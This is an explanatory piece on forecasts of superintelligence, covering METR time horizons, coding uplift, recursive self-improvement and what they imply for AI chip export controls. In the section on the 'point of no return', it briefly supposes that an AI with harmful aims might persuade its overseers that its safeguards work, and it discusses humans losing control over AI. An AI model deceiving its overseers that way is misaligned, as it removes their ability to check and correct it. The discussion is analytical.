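# Timelines to superintelligence and what they imply for chip exports and other policies

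## What do superintelligence, timelines and takeoff mean, and why do chips matter to them?

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Some forecasters expect it within one to three years, others expect it decades from now, and some doubt that it would change the world quickly once it arrived. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, and a "short" timeline is one of less than about five years. Governments have to act before the forecasters agree, and the merits of several policies they are considering depend largely on the timeline.

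The sale of advanced AI chips to China is the clearest example. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would license exports of Nvidia's H200, a highly capable chip but well short of the company's best. The sale looks reckless to someone who expects superintelligence in 2027, because it gives a rival computing power just when it matters most. Someone who expects AI progress to level off sees an ordinary export that earns Nvidia revenue and the US government a 25% cut.

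In August 2025, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that export controls might make little sense if David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was right that transformative AI was a long way off, since the economic case for the controls is weak. If he was wrong, it argued, dropping them could be catastrophic. Sacks had just declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", including the idea that one leading model would set off a sudden runaway, Fortune (2025) reported. A later commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, also concluded that looser chip controls may be right if superintelligence isn't imminent. Both arguments assume that slowing China down is desirable, which Transformer notes is open to debate, and both leave open exactly what has to be imminent.

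### The steps on the ladder

The most familiar term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, though definitions vary widely. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, said in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that the term made sense when AI systems could play only chess or Go, but means less now that systems are quite general. The literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* found that writers often use the many names for advanced AI interchangeably, and argued that the choice of name can affect policy agendas and how well a law can be enforced.

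Some forecasters have therefore mostly stopped forecasting AGI and instead forecast narrower steps, each with a test. The best-developed set comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its tests refer to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

| Step | What the AI can do | The model's test |
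|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | Working alone on 5% of the company's compute, it matches the output of all the human programmers working without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | It can take over AI research from the best human researchers | It also chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's top researcher, on 1% of the compute |
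| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | It is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

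The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher differ in "research taste", the skill of picking research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding gets experiments built faster, but somebody still has to know which ones are worth running. AGI, as the term is usually used, is roughly as capable as the top-expert-dominating AI, or slightly less.

The last test has some arithmetic in it. The AI Futures Project measures ability in standard deviations from the human median, and superintelligence has to satisfy

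$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

If the best human at some job is 4 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence is 12 above it. No exam could measure that, and the group concedes that its translation from skill at AI research to general ability is very rough. Still, an AI must be far better than the best humans to meet this definition. Other definitions are looser. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields, so an AI only slightly better than the best experts would qualify.

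So two people can name different years without disagreeing about what will happen. An extreme example comes from a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of all human occupations was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two events sound nearly the same. The AI Futures Project takes this gap as a sign that most of the experts had not thought much about the question, which seems fair.

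Careful forecasts show a smaller version of the same gap. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought the superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, but they gave top-expert-dominating AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Readers could therefore correctly summarize the post as "2027" or "roughly a coin flip", depending on the milestone. Both forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which people tend to leave out when they repeat the date.

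Takeoff is the period between the arrival of AI that can automate AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. If AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round of work faster, progress accelerates. People call this an intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more compute is available.

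An older definition measures takeoff by economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, and even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

As of December 2026, the leading models already do much of the programming at the companies that build them, though people still have better research ideas, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI. Four researchers from the research nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, and in November METR estimated that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety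 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can do little to check the estimate.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

People who agree on the step can still mean different dates when they talk about timelines, and Mowshowitz lists half a dozen. The three that matter most for policy are when the capability exists in a laboratory, when it changes the economy or military power, and when human choices can no longer alter the outcome.

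AI will reach a given level of capability in the laboratory before it does so in released products, and the public may not notice when that happens. AI companies hold unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that the recent acceleration in AI progress shows up only when one counts those internal models. A government that watches only released products therefore has an outdated picture of what AI can do.

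There is much more disagreement about how long a capability takes to have large effects outside the laboratory. One expert in the Irish Examiner's article said "enormous inertia in the real world" would delay any complete change in society. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do even inside the laboratories. Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. In these data, AI handles far shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmark trends imply, and he finds that the gap is widening. His argument makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. This missing evidence matters because METR found the speed-up at Anthropic.

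The third date is the "point of no return". The term comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), where it means the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, thought people would more likely lose this influence gradually than in a single day. He argued that the point of no return could easily come years before AI speeds up the world economy. AI capabilities would cause both economic growth and loss of control, but perhaps through different capabilities and with different delays, so there is no particular reason for the two to coincide.

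Cost could make them arrive at different times. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To accelerate the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and somebody has to design new products, build factories and get past incumbents and regulators. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, but it might be enough to steer a political faction or plan a war. An AI with harmful aims might need to do even less, perhaps only persuade the people in charge that its safeguards work.

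Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth picked up substantially only around 1850. Anyone relying on growth figures would have noticed Europe's dominance a century and a half late. He warns against leaning on the analogy, and the conquests took about two centuries, far slower than anything in current AI forecasts. He also says the economy could accelerate years before the point of no return. But if there is a serious chance that the point of no return comes first, a government that waits for AI to show up in economic statistics before setting its export policy may act too late to matter.

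### What the chips do

AI chips are processors built to do the vast amounts of simple arithmetic that AI models require. Developers link thousands of them in data centres and use them to train models, to run experiments on how to train better ones, and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

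Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 2.2 million). In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent more on R&D compute ($4.1 billion) than on inference ($2.7 billion) that year.

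The training run that produces a finished model takes a small part of a company's research compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released. The sample is small, but the pattern held across research compute budgets from $141 million to $5 billion.

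A company short of chips therefore loses the ability to train a very large model and can also try fewer ideas. But a company that is behind can watch what works for the leaders and skip some of the failed experiments, which should let it put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this but Z.ai's is not, so these figures aren't enough to determine how much compute a follower needs.

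Chips would also matter during takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's model, compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck once AI does all the coding. The automated researchers would themselves run on chips, so more chips would mean more researchers and more experiments.

### Why governments reach for compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can restrict where researchers work. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and look up their specifications,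 and a chip that one user is running at full capacity is unavailable to anyone else. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they draw so much power. By one estimate the paper cites, only around 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

The same paper also describes the limits of chip controls. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and some dangerous specialised models already need little. Controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. Customers who cannot buy chips may still rent time on them from a cloud provider, so restricting sales does not necessarily restrict use. A finished model is a file, so a thief can copy it and run it on comparatively few chips.

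What makes controls practical all the same is how few companies the supply chain runs through:

- **Design:** Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but Google's rival TPU chips have since become a large business, with shipments by its partner Broadcom reaching 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.
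- **Fabrication:** TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.
- **Lithography:** TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes, after decades of development.
- **Memory:** Leading AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor, and Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models.

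China is trying to build its own version of this chain, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, built its latest model with Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Brookings. China started far behind the United States, which had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance as of May 2025, compared with China's 15%, by Segal's figures.

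## How do forecasters work out a date for superintelligence?

Nobody can measure how far away superintelligence is, so forecasters who publish a date usually pick something they can measure, work out how fast it is growing, and estimate how high it must get before AI reaches a given milestone. They then calculate the date from those figures. Most of the disagreement is about the required level and whether the growth will last.

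For decades, forecasters usually extrapolated computing power and used the human brain as the target. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. Later forecasters estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, and allowed for better algorithms. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the best-known forecast of this kind, had a median of 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good record, but since 2025 it has preferred to extrapolate the capabilities of AI systems.

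### METR's time horizon

The most widely used trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals in those fields to attempt each one and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve for the AI's chance of success has roughly this form:

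$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $k$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and with $k = 1$ it would be a quarter as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knew the code would often be much quicker.

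METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. Growth has been faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and finds that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

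METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. In January METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses one estimate from that period, which gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. That range covers about a year of progress at the current pace.

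Witkin raises more basic objections in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are too contrived to reveal much about real jobs and that METR timed too few people, who weren't typical of the workforce. METR itself lists ways the tasks in its original suite differ from real jobs: a computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and few punish mistakes. A uniform error in the human times would have little effect on forecast dates. If every time were twice as long as it should be, the true horizon would be half as long, and AIs would reach any given horizon only 3.6 months later than the trend suggests. An error that grew with the length of the task would matter more, because it would distort the growth rate.

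The same reasoning applies to the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that follow METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months. But if the gap is growing, as Naam finds, AI is improving more slowly on real work than on the benchmark, so the benchmark's doubling time is the wrong one to extrapolate.

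OpenAI's figures leave some doubt about how fast AI agents are improving at research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, which suggests that the length of task they could manage at a fairly low success rate more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with METR's pace, but also with one not much faster than the old trend of doubling every seven months.

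### Which horizon would be enough?

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide what horizon an automated coder needs, and there is little evidence to go on. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo was unsure whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the coder would need a horizon of 100 years. His median estimate was three years. He cut it to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

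The choice affects the date less than those numbers suggest. Start from 27 hours, double every 3.6 months, and count 2,000 working hours to a year. The horizon then reaches one working month in about 10 months, one year in 22 months, three years in 28 months and 100 years in 46 months. A requirement 1,200 times as long delays the date by three years, from autumn 2027 to autumn 2030. (These dates are somewhat early, because Kokotajlo's requirement is for 80% success and 27 hours is a 50% horizon.)

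The shape of the curve can matter more. If AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, the horizon must become infinite at some point, which requires the doublings to keep getting faster. Kokotajlo and his colleagues therefore prefer a curve with ever-faster doublings, which they call superexponential. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. In December 2025, switching from the superexponential curve to a steady one delayed Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034, with his other inputs unchanged. It isn't yet possible to tell from the data which curve is right, because the two look alike until quite late.

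### Uplift and revenue

In the same month, Kokotajlo wrote that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, if anyone had the data. By August 2026 there was enough data to try, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added both uplift and revenue to the AI Futures Model as alternatives to the time horizon.

All three methods use the same model, which projects "effective compute", or training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A company whose algorithms become twice as efficient counts as having twice the compute. Each method estimates how much effective compute training an automated coder requires, and the date is when the projection reaches that level. The authors then weight and combine the three results.

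For revenue, they related the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August the index was rising about 15 points a year. They expected revenue growth to slow and used a median of fivefold to sevenfold growth a year. They also had to guess what a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is a concrete number, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, so it is an indirect measure of how well AI writes code.

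The forecasters give uplift the most weight. It is harder to measure than a time horizon, but it is clearer what level would show that AI can replace every programmer. Such an AI should make coding many times faster, and estimates of how many times differ far less than estimates of the required time horizon. The forecasters also expect uplift to grow more steadily, so the date depends less on whether the curve bends.

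### The uplift model, worked through

The simplest version needs three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows is the gain, uplift minus 1. If the gain doubles every $d$ months, from a present uplift of $u_0$ to a target of $U$, the time required is

$$T = d \times \log_2 \frac{U - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

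All of the inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lower limit for present uplift, because a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks those results are too low, since programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. At the high end, responses to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, where one would expect AI to help less than in coding alone.

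The doubling time rests largely on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. This figure wouldn't be distorted if staff overrated their tools by a constant factor, but the two surveys are hardly comparable. The 1.25x is a median among people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

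The formula shows how much each input matters, counting from mid-August 2026:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Target | Months needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

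Present uplift affects the date more than the target does. Raising the target to 32x, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months, while the two inputs drawn from Anthropic's surveys, a high present uplift and a fast doubling, together bring it forward by a year. Forecasters tend to accept or reject both inputs depending on whether they trust the surveys, so they can easily end up a year or more apart when looking at the same evidence.

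Yet even the lowest plausible starting value puts the automated coder in 2030 if the gain keeps doubling every five months. Starting from 2x, it would arrive in 2040 only if the doubling time were about 40 months, eight times Kokotajlo's estimate. Anyone who expects it that late must therefore believe that growth will slow drastically or stop, not just doubt today's uplift. There are respectable reasons to expect a slowdown, separate from doubts about today's uplift, and two surveys can't rule one out.

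The full model gave Kokotajlo an earlier date than the simple one because its doublings get faster as AI starts to speed up AI research. In August, his final median for an automated coder was November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. They differed far more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

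The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo said this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and concede that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. All three also use the same projection of effective compute, so an error in it would affect them all. Within three months, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up much more than the model had predicted. Even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November, according to Lifland and colleagues.

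### From automated coder to superintelligence

Once AI does all the coding, the next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which depends on AI's research taste. The AI Futures Model estimates the date of this milestone from how good that taste is at the start, how fast it improves, and how much the faster coding helps when chips for experiments are scarce.

This part of the model has much less data behind it. The December 2025 estimate of how fast research taste grows was based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. Some direct tests now exist, but their results conflict. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked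 models to design new AI evaluations, which is a large part of what its own researchers do, its staff judged none of the results useful. A forecast based on the first result would have a shorter gap between the automated coder and the superhuman researcher than one based on the second.

After that the AI does all the research, and the date depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. Better taste shortens the doublings by making every experiment more valuable, but they lengthen as new ideas get harder to find. If each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, five doublings take less than three times as long as the first, and an endless series would take only 3.3 times as long. If each takes 20% longer, five doublings take more than seven times as long as the first. In simulations using Lifland's inputs from December 2025, with taste the only thing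 improving, each doubling took longer than the last in the median case, but doublings got faster in 38% of runs. Growing supplies of compute speed up research in either case.

An August update to the forecasting model added a delay that had been overlooked. A company that discovers a better algorithm has to train a new AI with it before the AI becomes smarter, and counting that time makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasting model still leaves out AI that designs and manufactures better chips, which would shorten the slow takeoffs. Halstead corrects for this by hand, capping the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations. In a quarter of them he also sets a minimum of six months, in case there are unforeseen bottlenecks. These limits are reasonable guesses, but a date for superintelligence depends on many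 more guesses than a date for the automated coder does.

### What the extrapolation assumes

Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes will continue. One cause is that AI companies have been buying more chips every year, but by one estimate in *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, continuing at that pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The post also predicted an earlier slowdown, with a return towards seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Much of the faster progress since 2024 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and companies can't keep multiplying the compute they use for this once it takes up a large share of the total. Kokotajlo also thought in December 2025 that a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, though the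 post's prediction still has a year to run.

Training data could also run short. The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland moves his dates later partly because artificial data may not be good enough to keep pace. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the trend across METR's whole series, which starts in 2019, would last until about 2033, and the faster trend that began in 2024 would last until about 2029.

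Extrapolation also assumes that AI won't get stuck on a last set of tasks. Suppose AI does most of a programmer's work instantly and the programmer does the rest at the old speed. If 10% of the work remains, the uplift can't exceed 10x, and to reach 20x no more than 5% can remain. The last few per cent are probably also the hardest to automate. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that people would stay better at some coding tasks forever, so in its model AI eventually learns them all. That seems right in the long run, but the forecasts are about the next few years, and uplift could rise to 10x on schedule and then stay there for some time. Halstead suggests this could happen if AI becomes technically brilliant faster than it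 becomes honest and sensible enough to work unchecked.

Finally, the forecasters assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The project made this explicit only in August. Before that, its published notes implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other deliberate delays, while some of the authors were assuming there would be none, so the older dates aren't strictly comparable with the new ones. A government can't treat such a date as fixed when it decides whether to restrict chips or slow AI development, because that decision could change the date. The August version of the model now simulates training runs, so its users can estimate the size of the change by reducing the compute available to AI developers and seeing how much later the milestones arrive.

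## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and could the speed-up feed itself?

The shortest timelines to superintelligence rely on AI speeding up AI research. This is probably already happening at Anthropic, where the best outside estimate is that models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. But Anthropic kept adding chips and staff during that time, so its record can't show whether progress would continue to accelerate without more of them. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone requires that it would, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

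### The loop with compute held fixed

If a company's supply of chips stops growing and AI does all of its research, progress has to come from software, such as better algorithms and training data. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers to look for the next improvement. But that improvement is harder to find, because the researchers have already made the easy ones.

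The balance between these two effects depends on the returns to research effort, or $r$. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, doubles once. If $S$ is efficiency and $E$ is cumulative effort, then

$$S \propto E^{r}$$

Doubling $S$ means multiplying $E$ by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new work as the one before. By then the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes

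$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last one. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings, compared with the first | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 2.9 | 7 |

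Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that once AI does all the research, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months if $r$ stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, stresses that the data are limited.

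A lot depends on whether $r$ would stay at these levels. With $r$ at 1.2, the table's 20 doublings amount to a millionfold gain in efficiency. By comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold in seven years, which is fewer than ten doublings. With $r$ at 1.9, seven doublings would be enough, which is well within the range of past experience.

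The value of $r$ today is also quite uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives exactly 1, the borderline. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 1.5x a year for small models to 10x a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in research effort, those estimates would put $r$ anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

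### Is the loop strong enough now?

People still do much of the research, so the loop is weaker today than it would be under full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, try to measure how much weaker. They ask whether better AI now raises research productivity enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

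$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain from better AI} \times \text{AI gain from better algorithms} > 1$$

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and set the first quantity at 1 and the last at 6.5. The middle quantity must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a one-point increase in a model's score has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

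The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero at the start, and Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x uplift. That is $\ln 4 / 16$, or about 9% per point, so the loop had a little over half the strength it needed to feed itself. The economists think the 4x figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

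However, changing one of the economists' other inputs could reverse the result. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point is enough. With an uplift of 2x, the gain per point is only about 4%, which is below both thresholds. The result therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress and the size of the uplift, both of which outsiders know only roughly. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the economists expect the gain from each additional point to be rising. In a summary for METR, two of them said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

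Even a loop that passed the test might stop early, because AI may be able to improve only some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Some tasks also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

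AI is improving fastest at tasks that a computer can score. Anthropic has a recurring test in which a model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported that the best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Speeding up training code is useful, but success at it is only weak evidence of whether AI can invent a better way to train models.

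### Do better models need bigger experiments?

The least settled question about the loop is whether researchers can keep testing ideas with little compute. Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers might have to test it at large scale. But they can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used company data to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

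Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by about 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x for small ones. Some of the gain therefore appears only when developers also scale up. In an extreme version, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ is larger than $T$, better algorithms make no difference until more chips arrive. Nobody thinks the real relationship is that stark. But the closer it is to being true, the more control a government gains over the loop by controlling chips.

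Better judgement about which experiments to run would ease the shortage. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran them. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. This efficiency measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the 2.3-fold advantage carried over to research on the largest models, it would be like having more than twice as many chips for experiments. It may not, because the hardest choices at a leading company concern experiments far too expensive to include in a test.

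Anthropic's own evidence is similar but less dramatic. The company compared Claude's choices about what to do next in a project with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

Training also takes time, however good the judgement behind it. A large run can last three months or more, so a company that had to finish one before each new round of research could complete at most about four rounds a year. Chan and colleagues mention that a company could instead keep improving a model after its main training run, but they don't know how far this can go.

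### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on how fast a leading AI company is progressing. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about 15 interviews. The team saw test scores for unreleased models and internal records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents.

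On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that an analysis that left out Anthropic's newest unreleased models had put the speed-up at 1.7 times.

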